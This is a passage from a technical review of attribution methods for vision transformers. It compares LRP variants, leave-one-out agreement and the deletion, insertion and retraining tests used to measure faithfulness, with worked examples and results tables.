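Tuning γ for a new model takes a lot of computation, since every candidate setting needs its own removal test on many images. If we tune γ with a test that blacks out pixels, a good score on the same kind of test is partly a result of the tuning. A user with a different purpose, such as finding evidence against a class, might also prefer a smaller γ.

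### Relevance for positions

When LRP reaches the sum of a patch's embedding and its position vector, part of the relevance belongs to the position vector. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore this part, so it is missing from the map. A conservation test that stops at the combined vectors, like the one by Ali and colleagues, doesn't detect the loss.

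The proposed rule, PA-LRP, splits the relevance in proportion to the two parts, entry by entry:

R(Pᵢ) = Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Eᵢ + ε) · R(zᵢ)

Eᵢ is the patch's embedding, Pᵢ is its position vector, and zᵢ is their sum. If an entry of zᵢ is 4, with 3 from the patch and 1 from its position, and its relevance is 8, the patch gets 6 and the position gets 2. Some newer transformers instead rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. For these models, PA-LRP splits the relevance of the rotated queries and keys equally between their content and the rotation, and collects the position's share separately in every layer.

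On DeiT, a ViT with learned position vectors, the positions accounted for 16.75% of the total relevance in the smallest model, 22.39% in the middle one and 9.22% in the largest. Bakish and colleagues add this relevance to each patch's score and otherwise use AttnLRP's rules. The table gives, in percent, the area under the accuracy curve when they masked the image in order of score, and the overlap of the maps with object outlines.

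| Model | Method | Lowest first (higher is better) | Highest first (lower is better) | Overlap with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | AttnLRP | 52.2 | 10.8 | 50.1 |
| DeiT-Base | PA-LRP | 55.0 | 9.9 | 51.4 |
| DeiT-Small | AttnLRP | 50.7 | 10.5 | 50.0 |
| DeiT-Small | PA-LRP | 53.5 | 9.1 | 51.7 |
| DeiT-Tiny | AttnLRP | 43.8 | 2.8 | 52.9 |
| DeiT-Tiny | PA-LRP | 50.1 | 3.6 | 55.9 |

These scores are for the predicted class. PA-LRP is consistently better at finding patches that don't matter, by about 4 points on average, but not consistently better at finding the most important ones. When Bakish and colleagues explained the correct label instead, PA-LRP was worse than AttnLRP on DeiT-Base as well as DeiT-Tiny in the highest-first test.

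The improvement may not come entirely from the positions. The final PA-LRP map sums only positive relevance, so it no longer conserves the total, and the vision experiments don't separate the effect of this step from that of the positions. When Bakish and colleagues stopped collecting positive relevance separately from each layer in a LLaMA 2 experiment, one score fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below plain AttnLRP's 0.779. This result may not carry over to a DeiT, where positions enter in only one place, but it shows that how relevance is summed can matter as much as the positions.

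Maps made from position relevance alone looked about as good as AttnLRP's maps and covered more of each object. Bakish and colleagues take this to mean that positions carry information about structure and extent. Part of the similarity may have a simpler explanation, since both maps divide up the same R(zᵢ) and a token with a lot of relevance therefore tends to stand out in both.

A position vector is the same for every image, so its relevance isn't evidence from the picture. Bakish and colleagues defend crediting this relevance to the token with an example in which the values are constant and attention depends only on position. Existing LRP rules score every token zero in this example, which they call unfaithful. But the output stays the same whatever the tokens contain, so the dummy condition requires a score of zero. If we instead remove a token from the sequence, the output can change,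 and zero is wrong. PA-LRP therefore suits an explanation of what each token contributed, while a map of what the pixels contributed should leave out the relevance assigned to position.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

CP-LRP and AttnLRP both give a total relevance of 7 on f, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. In October 2025, You et al. compared them on implementation invariance and agreement with leave-one-out, and found problems with AttnLRP on both.

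The first argument uses x₁·x₂·x₃ at (2, 3, 4), which equals 24. A network can compute this as (x₁·x₂)·x₃ or as x₁·(x₂·x₃), and AttnLRP splits the relevance equally at each multiplication:

| Order of multiplication | First split | Final scores |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁·x₂)·x₃ | 12 to x₁·x₂, 12 to x₃ | (6, 6, 12) |
| x₁·(x₂·x₃) | 12 to x₁, 12 to x₂·x₃ | (12, 6, 6) |

The function is the same, but x₁ and x₃ swap scores because we apply the equal split in two steps. Leave-one-out gives (24, 24, 24) either way. Achtibat and colleagues also derived the equal split for products of any number of factors, and applying it to the whole expression at once gives (8, 8, 8), the Shapley values.

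In ordinary attention, the softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping, but linear attention has no softmax. You et al. trained a linear-attention network to recognise handwritten digits in 14 × 14 images, with 85% accuracy, and built two versions with the same weights, one computing (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV). The AttnLRP maps of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, while Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out each gave identical maps for both versions.

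Despite this invariance, Integrated Gradients' scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores. AttnLRP's correlation was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Before computing correlations, You and colleagues rescaled each map to sum to 1. If they divided by the signed total, any map with a negative total would have changed sign, so the negative and near-zero correlations need some caution.

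The second experiment used two versions of BERT, a 12-layer text transformer, trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. The SST dataset contains single sentences, and IMDB contains long reviews. You et al. masked one token at a time to get the leave-one-out scores. They also removed tokens in order of score, starting with either the least or the most relevant. The deletion gap is the least-relevant-first result minus the most-relevant-first result, so higher is better.

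| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has a slightly larger deletion gap. On IMDB, the two methods correlate with leave-one-out nearly equally, and CP-LRP has the larger deletion gap.

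On f, AttnLRP's scores (3, 3, 1) correlate perfectly with the leave-one-out scores (6, 6, 1), while CP-LRP's (0, 6, 1) have a correlation of only 0.36. The SST result is the opposite, so the equal split is unlikely to be what harms AttnLRP there. You and colleagues suspect the softmax rule and suggest two reasons.

One reason is that a softmax with equal inputs produces uniform attention, and LRP spreads relevance over the tokens even though none of them contributed. This reason applies more to older rules than to AttnLRP's, which multiplies by the comparison and so gives no relevance to a comparison of zero. The other reason is that a straight-line approximation at the current comparisons can misestimate the effect of completely removing a token. The two-patch example had an error of this kind, giving −0.55 instead of −1.5. You et al. expect the error to be worst when the comparisons are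 large but similar.

To find where the error arises, they replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in only some layers of BERT. On SST, switching layers 8 to 12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.53, while switching layers 1 to 5 raised it only to 0.26. Among single layers, switching the tenth gave the highest correlation, 0.32. These results support the claim that the softmax rule does most of its harm in the middle and later layers. The pattern was different on IMDB, where switching the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and switching the first seven to nine layers gave the highest value, 0.30.

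Mixing the two methods sometimes worked better than using either alone. On SST, using AttnLRP's rules in the first layer and CP-LRP's in the other eleven gave a deletion gap of 0.98, compared with 0.83 for AttnLRP alone and 0.79 for CP-LRP alone. Switching the first layer from AttnLRP to CP-LRP lowered the gap from 0.98 to 0.79 when the other layers used CP-LRP, but raised it from 0.83 to 0.87 when they used AttnLRP. Because the effect of changing one layer depends so much on the others, it would be risky to choose a rule for each layer from these figures.

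Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard, because it misses inputs that can substitute for each other. The table suggests this matters for long reviews, which tend to repeat their verdict. On IMDB, leave-one-out's deletion gap was only about half that of either LRP method. Part of the difference may come from the test, which removed tokens in blocks of 16, while leave-one-out scored them one at a time. Even so, a low correlation with leave-one-out is not enough to show that a map is unfaithful.

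You et al. propose applying LRP to a whole attention block as one unit, so that the scores wouldn't depend on how the code groups the operations inside it, but they don't develop such a rule. They also didn't test a ViT, where the results are likely to differ for two reasons. Neighbouring patches are often redundant, which makes leave-one-out less reliable. LRP for ViTs also uses the γ-rule in the linear layers, which changes the scores much more than the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP does.

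## How faithfulness is measured

Nobody knows the correct patch scores for a real photograph, so researchers can't check an attribution against them. Completeness error tests only the total of the scores, and correlation with leave-one-out is misleading when patches are redundant. Most papers remove patches in order of score and record how the target changes. Most of the results tables in the earlier sections come from such tests. Their results depend partly on choices unrelated to the attribution, above all on what replaces a removed patch.

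### Deletion and insertion

For a ViT with 196 patches, the deletion test has five steps:

1. Compute the attribution and sort the patches from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Run the network on the original image and record the target.
3. Replace the highest-scoring patch with a fill, such as black, and record the target again.
4. Replace the next patch as well, and continue until the fill covers the whole image.
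5. Plot the recorded values against the share of patches removed and take the area under the curve.

If the scores are faithful, this most-relevant-first curve drops early and the area under it is small. Removing the lowest-scoring patches first gives a least-relevant-first curve, which should stay high for as long as possible. The insertion test starts with every patch replaced by the fill and restores the patches from the highest score down, so the target should recover quickly.

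If both tests use the same fill, insertion is the least-relevant-first test run backwards. With 196 patches, inserting the 50 highest-scoring ones produces the same image as removing the 146 lowest-scoring ones. But the fills often differ. *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) starts insertion from a blurred image but ends deletion with a black one. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which concerns vision-language models, uses blurring for both tests.

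Suppose a method ranks the inputs of f = x₁·x₂ + x₃ at (2, 3, 1) with x₂ first, x₁ second and x₃ last. Setting the inputs to zero one at a time in that order takes the output from 7 to 1, 1 and 0. The opposite order takes it from 7 to 6, 0 and 0. The second curve minus the first is 0, 5, −1 and 0, so the method's score, which is the mean gap, is 1. The reversed ranking scores −1, and a random ranking scores 0 on average.

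Only the order of the scores affects this result. The scores (3, 3, 1), (6, 6, 1) and (3, 2, 1) all get a gap of 1, although only the first list sums to the output. CP-LRP's scores, (0, 6, 1), put x₃ ahead of x₁ and do worse:

| Scores on f | Highest first | Mean | Lowest first | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 1), (6, 6, 1) or (3, 2, 1) | 7, 1, 1, 0 | 2.25 | 7, 6, 0, 0 | 3.25 | 1 |
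| (0, 6, 1) | 7, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 7, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two tests that make up the gap favour different scores here. The scores (0, 6, 1) win the highest-first test because x₁ contributes nothing once x₂ is gone, so removing x₃ next lowers the output sooner. They lose the lowest-first test badly. For g = min(1, x₁ + x₂), every removal order gives 1, 1 and 0, so the gap is zero whatever the scores are.

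Papers use many names for these quantities:

| What the test measures | Names | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the highest-first curve | Deletion, MoRF (most relevant first), MIF (most influential first), positive perturbation | Lower |
| Area over the highest-first curve (the average drop) | AOPC | Higher |
| Area under the lowest-first curve | LeRF (least relevant first), LIF, negative perturbation | Higher |
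| Area under the curve as patches return, highest first | Insertion | Higher |
| Lowest-first area minus highest-first area | Symmetric relevance gain (SRG), or "faithfulness" in Su and Luo's tables | Higher |

For the first ranking of f, the drops are 0, 6, 6 and 7, so AOPC is 4.75, which is 7 minus the 2.25 in the earlier table.

Two results for a metric with the same name may not be comparable. Some papers record the class probability, and others record the accuracy over many images. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. *Tracing the Evidence* ranks patches by the absolute value of their scores, so a patch with a large negative score is removed early, which may raise the model's output for the target class.

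The sharpness of a map also affects its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion favours methods that pick out important regions sharply. With finer grids, the deletion score of the paper's own method improved from 0.097 to 0.090, while its insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. The network was the same throughout, so reporting only one of the two tests can favour a method because of its resolution.

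### Testing the sizes of the scores

A heatmap shows more than an order, since a patch twice as bright as another looks twice as important. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, designed the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo, to take the sizes into account. It also removes groups of pixels separately instead of cumulatively:

1. Sort the pixels by score and divide them into K equal groups, usually ten. In a 224 × 224 image, each group covers about as much area as 20 patches.
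2. Replace one group with the image's mean colour, record the drop in the predicted class's probability, and restore the group. Repeat for the other groups.
3. For every pair of groups, take the difference between their total scores. Count it as positive if the higher-scoring group caused at least as large a drop as the other, and as negative otherwise.
4. Add up the results and divide by the sum of their absolute values.

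The coefficient lies between −1 and 1 and averages zero for random scores. On f, with each input as its own group, the drops are 6, 6 and 1. The scores (3, 3, 1) put every pair in the right order, so their coefficient is 1. For CP-LRP's scores, (0, 6, 1), the pairs contribute 5, 6 and −1, which gives 10/12, or 0.83. CP-LRP puts one pair in the wrong order, but this lowers the coefficient only a little because the two scores are close. The same mistake reduced the removal gap from 1 to 0.

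SaCo still only partly tests the sizes of the scores. The scores (100, 100, 1) also get a SaCo of 1 on f, because the sizes only determine how much each pair counts. SaCo also handles redundancy poorly, as leave-one-out does, because it removes each group alone. On g, removing either input alone causes no drop, so the scores (1, 0) get a perfect 1. Grouping helps when redundant patches have similar scores and fall into the same group.

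Wu and colleagues applied SaCo and four cumulative tests to ten attribution methods, on three ViTs and three image datasets. SaCo's correlations with the cumulative tests were 0.18 to 0.22, while the cumulative tests' correlations with each other averaged 0.48. Random attribution scores had a SaCo close to zero on all three datasets, but they sometimes ranked above established methods on the cumulative tests. For one photograph of a linnet, removing the 30% of pixels with the highest scores lowered the class probability by more than 0.9, even when the scores were random. Removing more pixels barely changed the probability, so AOPC was high for both good and bad maps.

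The cumulative tests also gave conflicting rankings. Integrated Gradients ranked first on the three that removed the highest-scoring parts of the image first, and last on the one that removed the lowest-scoring parts first. SaCo avoids this choice of order, but its results depend on K, the number of groups. The attention-based method ATTCAT ranked sixth of ten methods with five groups, third with ten and a close second with twenty. With ten groups, the methods' average SaCo scores on ImageNet ranged from 0.01 to 0.46, well below the maximum of 1.

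Magnitude-aligned scoring (MAS), which Walker and colleagues also use, tests the sizes of the scores differently. At each step of the insertion test, it compares how far the target has recovered with the share of the total attribution restored so far, and subtracts the mismatch. For f in the order x₂, x₁, x₃, the recovered shares of the output are 0, 0, 0.86 and 1. With the scores (3, 3, 1), the restored shares of the attribution are 0, 0.43, 0.86 and 1. The mismatch at the second point arises because x₂ has no effect until x₁ is also restored. Removing it would require a score of 0 for x₂ and 6 for x₁, which would reverse their order. MAS does distinguish (3, 3, 1) from the double-counting (6, 6, 1), which also has a mismatch at the third point.

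### Masked images and the choice of fill

The main objection to removal tests is that altered images can be unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in the class score may not come from the missing evidence. This objection led Sundararajan and colleagues to prefer axioms. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls the problem one of the most serious flaws of removal tests and uses randomly chosen pixels to show it. Removing them leaves scattered gaps that can lower the score even if the pixels carried little information.

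*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* compared occlusion, Integrated Gradients and LRP on two convolutional networks. Integrated Gradients produced by far the fastest initial drop, but its curve then levelled off. The review treats the early drop as a sign of adversarial examples, which are small changes that fool the network, and notes that occlusion and LRP didn't cause them. A fast drop can therefore show where the network is easy to disrupt, even if the network relies mainly on something else.

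The choice of fill matters even for a linear model. Let T = x₁ + 2x₂ at (3, 2). If we replace inputs with zero, removing x₁ lowers T by 3 and removing x₂ lowers it by 4, so x₂ should rank first. If we replace them with 1.5, the drops are 1.5 and 1, so x₁ should rank first. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The fills included noise, constant colours, local averages and fills that keep part of the image's frequency content. The ranking of methods by deletion score changed considerably with the fill, and the paper reports the same instability for ViTs.

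*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight colour schemes for masking image segments and found that filling each segment with its own average colour concealed less information than using one colour throughout. The problem grew as the segments got smaller, because a small segment is often nearly uniform, so filling it with its average colour changes it little.

A faithfulness test can favour explanation methods that handle removed pixels the same way it does. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) showed on handwritten digits that a test that replaced removed pixels with zeros favoured explanations that also used zeros, and that a test that used a surrogate model favoured explanations based on a surrogate. Shapley values did best in both cases, probably because the test and the Shapley formula both use subsets of every size.

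### Separating the ranking from the fill

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the choice of fill and other settings matter. They combined five fills, four region sizes and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 test set-ups and ran each on 100 ImageNet photographs. The highest-first test produced 17 different rankings of the same methods, and the lowest-first test produced 23. Three of the methods show how far the rankings can diverge:

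| Fill | Ranking, highest first | Ranking, lowest first |
|---|---|---|
| Content from a random training image | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Content from a diffusion model | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient |

Someone who wants Integrated Gradients to win can choose a set-up in which it does.

They explain this using R, the area under the curve for removing regions in random order. R measures how much of the original prediction survives under a given fill, and it was highest with a diffusion model, which paints plausible content into the gaps. If the target is a probability, the area under a highest-first curve can't go below 0, so a method can beat random by at most R. The area under a lowest-first curve can't exceed 1, so a method can beat random by at most 1 − R on that test. The highest-first test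 therefore leaves little room to tell methods apart when a disruptive fill makes R small, and the lowest-first test has the same problem when a gentle fill makes R large.

Subtracting one area from the other gives the symmetric relevance gain. R cancels, and the two gains have a combined limit of 1 for every fill. This measure reduced the number of different rankings from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring, low-ranked methods. Across the 40 set-ups, the variance of LRP's score was 0.0110 in the highest-first test, 0.0128 in the lowest-first test and 0.0005 for the symmetric gain.

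Shapley values still scored higher with the test's own fill (0.47) than with the worst alternative (0.40), but even the lower score beat LRP's 0.35. Since changing the fill alone shifted the score by 0.07, a difference of a few hundredths between two methods may come from the fill.

Random scores also beat established methods in both tests when R was low. This may explain part of what Wu and colleagues found, because a disruptive fill makes almost any removal look effective. With the less disruptive masking in Covert and colleagues' tests of ViT Shapley, the random order did worse than every method in the earlier table.

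However, agreement between set-ups does not show that the ranking is correct. All 40 set-ups measure the effect of removing regions, so a method could do consistently well because it suits such tests. Blücher and colleagues obtained their rankings only on ResNet-50s, so the 7 rankings may not hold for ViTs.

### What vision transformers tolerate

In a ViT, we can avoid the fill by leaving a patch's token out of the sequence. Blücher and colleagues compared this with painting over regions. Leaving tokens out preserved the original prediction about as well as filling regions with the diffusion model, and the activations inside the network were similar too. This supports leaving tokens out as a faster alternative to a generative fill.

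Walker and colleagues found that a ViT may need only a small part of an image. They started with a blurred photograph and restored the patches that raised the class probability most. On average, restoring 48 of 196 patches brought ViT-Base back to 90% of its original probability, and 6.5 of 49 were enough for a version with 32-pixel patches. These were the best patches a search could find, so a random quarter of the image would probably do much worse.

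The effect of hiding parts of an image also depends on how the network was trained. Blücher and colleagues' study includes two ResNet-50s, one of which was trained with heavy image augmentation. That network still predicted the correct class with much of the image hidden under a constant colour, while the other's confidence fell quickly. We therefore can't assume that every ViT tolerates missing patches, but a random-order curve for the model in question would show whether it does.

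### Retraining on the altered images

Another way to address the objection is to train a new network on the altered images, so that it is tested on the kind of images it was trained on. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this method, called remove-and-retrain (ROAR), in 2019. Researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset, retrain and measure the new network's accuracy, which should be low if the attributions are good. Many popular attribution methods lowered accuracy no more than removing pixels at random did.

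Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that this result is weak evidence about the methods. Pixels with large negative attributions are not removed and often lie on the object, so the new network can learn to recognise the object from what remains. A pixel can get a negative attribution even when it supports the right class. For example, if it raises the score for "kite" a little and the scores for other birds a lot, it lowers the probability of "kite".

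The reversed procedure keeps the highest-scoring pixels, so a good attribution should lead to high accuracy. One version starts from the original network and adjusts only its final classifier. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

In small tests with 90% of the pixels removed, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all scored worse than random under ROAR. Under the keep-and-train versions, Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets. Cai and colleagues had expected this on theoretical grounds, so they take it as support for the new procedure. That reasoning is circular if the procedure is meant to show which method is best.

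On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues measured the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the most relevant pixels and one for removing them. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on ResNet-50 but 3.3 on Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows. They attribute the low Swin score to Integrated Gradients itself and suggest saturation along the path or effects that cancel. They may be right, but anyone who counts the ResNet-50 result in favour of the test because it agrees with theory should also count the Swin result against it.

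Retraining also changes what we are measuring, because an attribution explains one network, and a retrained network may use features that the first one ignored. Adjusting only the classifier keeps the original feature-extraction layers, so the result is more relevant to the original network, though the classifier still differs.

### Object outlines and randomised networks

Many papers also compare heatmaps with hand-drawn outlines of objects. As with the boxes in DAVE's tests, overlap is evidence of faithfulness only if we already know that the network relies on the object. A method that found the most prominent object would score well without using the classifier.

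Parameter-randomisation checks test whether a map depends on the network's trained weights. Researchers replace some or all of those weights with random numbers, compute the map again and compare it with the original. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal. Julius Adebayo and colleagues used such checks in 2018 and, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), found that some methods gave similar maps for a trained network and a random one. Some of the maps for random networks even looked plausible.

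How much a failed randomisation test proves is debatable, because some similarity between the attribution maps before and after randomisation is reasonable. In a ViT, the residual connections still carry each patch's content past the randomised steps. Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so a bird on a black background keeps its outline under any weights. How much similarity should count as a failure depends on the method and on how many layers we randomise.

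Passing the weight-randomisation check is also weak evidence that a method is faithful. A method that outputs fresh random noise each time would pass, because its map changes completely when we randomise the weights. But its map also changes when we leave the weights alone, and its removal gap averages zero. The check can detect a method that hardly depends on the trained weights, but a larger change between the maps before and after randomisation doesn't mean the method is more faithful.

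### Optimising the test itself

If a removal test defines a good attribution, we could skip the theory and search for the order that scores best. Metric-Driven Attribution (MDA), the method that Walker and colleagues propose, does this for ViTs:

1. Start with a blurred image and restore the patch that raises the class probability most. Repeat until the probability reaches 90% of its original value.
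2. Order the remaining patches from a black image, each time adding the patch that leaves the probability lowest. Reverse this part of the order, so that the patches added first rank last.
3. Choose sizes for the scores that keep the order and fit MAS as closely as possible.

To save time, MDA uses an existing attribution to narrow each step's search to 28 of the 196 patches. An explanation for ViT-Base then takes about 13 seconds.

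On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, MDA scored 0.856 for insertion, while the best of seven other methods scored 0.761. Its deletion score of 0.232 was worse than the best competitor's 0.196. An experiment on 100 photographs shows why. Walker and colleagues optimised the order for insertion alone, for deletion alone and for both:

| Order optimised for | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion − deletion |
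|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.888 | 0.501 | 0.387 |
| Deletion | 0.710 | 0.151 | 0.559 |
| Both | 0.864 | 0.259 | 0.605 |

The order that does best on insertion does very badly on deletion, where its score is more than twice that of any competitor in the larger comparison. The network and the photographs are the same in every row, so at least one of the first two orders must be a poor ranking of what the network relies on, even though each does extremely well on its own test. The different fills, blur and black, probably explain some of the conflict, but f shows that different orders can score best on the two tests even with a single fill.

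The search can also do badly on the metric it is meant to optimize. Starting from zero on f, restoring x₁ or x₂ alone doesn't change the output, while restoring x₃ raises it to 1. MDA would therefore pick x₃ first, which gives the order with a gap of −1, the worst possible. The same could happen in a ViT with patches that matter only in combination, like the spilled pills and the frowning face behind the "Despair" feature.

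Walker and colleagues report that MDA also leads on tests it didn't optimise. One of these removes pixels in order of score and records accuracy instead of probability, which is very close to the original objective. Another compares maps with object outlines, but they used scores from that same test to choose the setting that controls how widely the map spreads, so the lead is partly a result of tuning. Cai and colleagues cite a broader objection, that optimising a deletion test finds the sequence of removals that changes the prediction most, which need not reflect how the model normally works.

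*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with training. The method, designed mainly for language models, learns one score per component by gradient descent. Each training step draws a random number k and turns the scores into a soft mask whose values sum to k. It then blends each component with its replacement according to the mask, and adjusts the scores to preserve the chosen output. Since k varies, the same scores must work for every number of components kept. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores equal a weighted form of Integrated Gradients, so the method differs from that one through its further training.

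This approach can be defended because it answers a definite question. Arora and colleagues cite a theorem showing that methods satisfying completeness and linearity may predict how a model responds to input changes no better than guessing. They argue that users should state the task they care about and optimise for it. An optimised map is sensible for someone who wants to know which patches are enough to preserve a class score when the rest are replaced with a given fill.

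Their evidence on ViTs is a single photograph of a dog and a cat. The target was the logit for "basenji", the dog's breed, minus the logit for "Siamese cat", and each removed patch was replaced with its own average colour. After about 30 seconds of training, the method had the largest area under the curve of the methods compared, at 5.2 on a logarithmic scale. Keeping 2% of the patches, about four of 196, was enough to make "basenji" the top class. The dog's face and paws got the highest scores and the cat's face and ears the lowest.

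A method can score higher on that curve by increasing the original logit difference than by preserving it. Each point is the logit difference for the partly masked image divided by the difference for the full image, which was only 0.55. Keeping the dog and hiding the cat can push the difference far above 0.55, so the ratio can exceed 1. Arora and colleagues say the result confirms only that the method can optimise this objective on this image. They trained and tested on the same photograph with the same fill. A deletion test with black patches or omitted tokens would be more independent.

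## What the comparisons on class scores found

Published rankings of attribution methods for ViTs contradict each other. In two comparisons on ViT-Base, AttnLRP came first by a wide margin in 2024 and ranked below raw attention weights a year later. Both comparisons used deletion tests, but one removed pixels and the other removed whole tokens. The two papers may also have run different versions of AttnLRP.

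### Removing pixels

Achtibat and colleagues set pixels to zero in order of score on 3,200 ImageNet photographs and recorded the class logit after each step. The table gives the area between the lowest-first and highest-first curves. A larger area is better.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
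| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Most of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP with the ε-rule comes from using the γ-rule in the linear layers. On ViT-B/16, switching CP-LRP from the ε-rule to the γ-rule adds 3.53, and then replacing its attention rule with AttnLRP's adds 0.13. The two gains are 2.01 and 0.20 on ViT-L/16, and 1.92 and 0.07 on ViT-L/32. Without the γ-rule, CP-LRP does worse than KernelSHAP on two of the three models. The table doesn't include AttnLRP with the ε-rule, so we can't tell whether its attention rule would matter more without the γ-rule.

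Some of the low scores are weak evidence about the methods. The formula Achtibat and colleagues give for SmoothGrad averages the signed gradients without multiplying them by the pixel values. After preprocessing, a pixel can have a negative value. If its value is −1 and its gradient is 2, setting it to zero raises the logit by about 2, yet its positive gradient puts it among the first pixels removed. A ranking like this should do about as well as a random one, and it does, so the result doesn't show that smoothing is useless.

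Integrated Gradients ran with 20 steps, fewer than most users would choose for a transformer. On ViT-L/16, it did worse than Input×Gradient, which needs only one gradient computation.

KernelSHAP was also at a disadvantage. Achtibat and colleagues divided each image into about 100 irregular segments and sampled 2,000 subsets. All the pixels in a segment share one score, so their order within the segment is arbitrary. Achtibat and colleagues filled removed segments with 0.5, although the test uses zero. They report that filling with zero gave KernelSHAP a lower score, so the mismatch didn't hurt its result at this sample size. More subsets might have improved the score.

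Achtibat and colleagues also give the areas under the two curves behind the gap for four methods on ViT-B/16. One of the methods, AtMan, weakens the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect on the output.

| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.48 | 7.67 | 6.19 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.63 | 3.58 | −0.04 |
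| Gradient-weighted rollout | 4.01 | 6.22 | 2.60 |
| AtMan | 5.57 | 6.27 | 0.70 |

On the highest-first curve alone, SmoothGrad beats gradient-weighted rollout and AtMan, although its ranking is no better than random. This is probably because SmoothGrad scores each pixel separately, so removing its highest-scoring pixels leaves holes scattered over the whole image, which disrupt the network quickly regardless of where the evidence is. The other two methods score whole patches, so removing those leaves larger areas intact. Taking the difference between the highest-first and lowest-first curves corrects for this, because scattered holes do just as much damage when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first.

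The figures for gradient-weighted rollout are inconsistent. The reported gap is 2.60, but the difference between its two areas is 2.21, which would rank it below CP-LRP with the ε-rule on ViT-B/16.

AttnLRP does well on both curves, so scattered holes can't explain its lead. But like DAVE, it has an advantage over attention-based methods when a test sets pixels to zero. Achtibat and colleagues also tuned γ with removal tests of this kind.

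### Removing tokens

Mehri and colleagues ran the token-removal test from their ablation on 1,000 photographs, recording accuracy. Their main results use the highest-first curve, again reported as 100 minus the area under it, and their appendix also gives the lowest-first curve. In the next table, the gap is the sum of the first two columns minus 100, so it is the same kind of quantity as the gap in the pixel test. Higher is better in every column.

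| Method | ViT-B, highest first | ViT-B, lowest first | ViT-B, gap | Seven larger models, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libra FullGrad+ | 63.1 | 87.0 | 50.1 | 64.2 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 58.2 | 84.0 | 42.2 | 48.7 (six models) |
| Raw attention | 44.6 | 76.2 | 20.8 | 42.6 (six models) |
| Libra Input×Gradient | 38.6 | 80.2 | 18.8 | 45.1 |
| AttnLRP | 38.5 | 78.7 | 17.2 | 44.9 |
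| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | 78.0 | 13.4 | 32.1 |
| Rollout | 35.4 | 73.8 | 9.2 | 31.3 (six models) |
| Input×Gradient | 34.4 | 77.3 | 11.7 | 30.7 |
| CP-LRP (listed as AliLRP) | 33.3 | 77.8 | 11.1 | 39.8 |
| Random | 26.5 | 73.3 | −0.2 | 25.4 |

Seven of the eight models in the paper's main comparisons are ViTs larger than or different from ViT-B, and the last column averages their scores. Raw attention averages 42.6 and AttnLRP 42.0 on the six that both methods can explain. AttnLRP appears ahead in the last column because its average also includes a score of 62.2 on SigLIP-L, where raw attention has no score because the model has no class token.

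An average also hides how much AttnLRP's score varies:

| Method | ViT-L | EVA2-S | BEiT2-L | FlexiViT-L | CLIP-H | DeiT3-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 41.8 | 63.5 | 37.7 | 21.8 | 46.7 | 40.7 |
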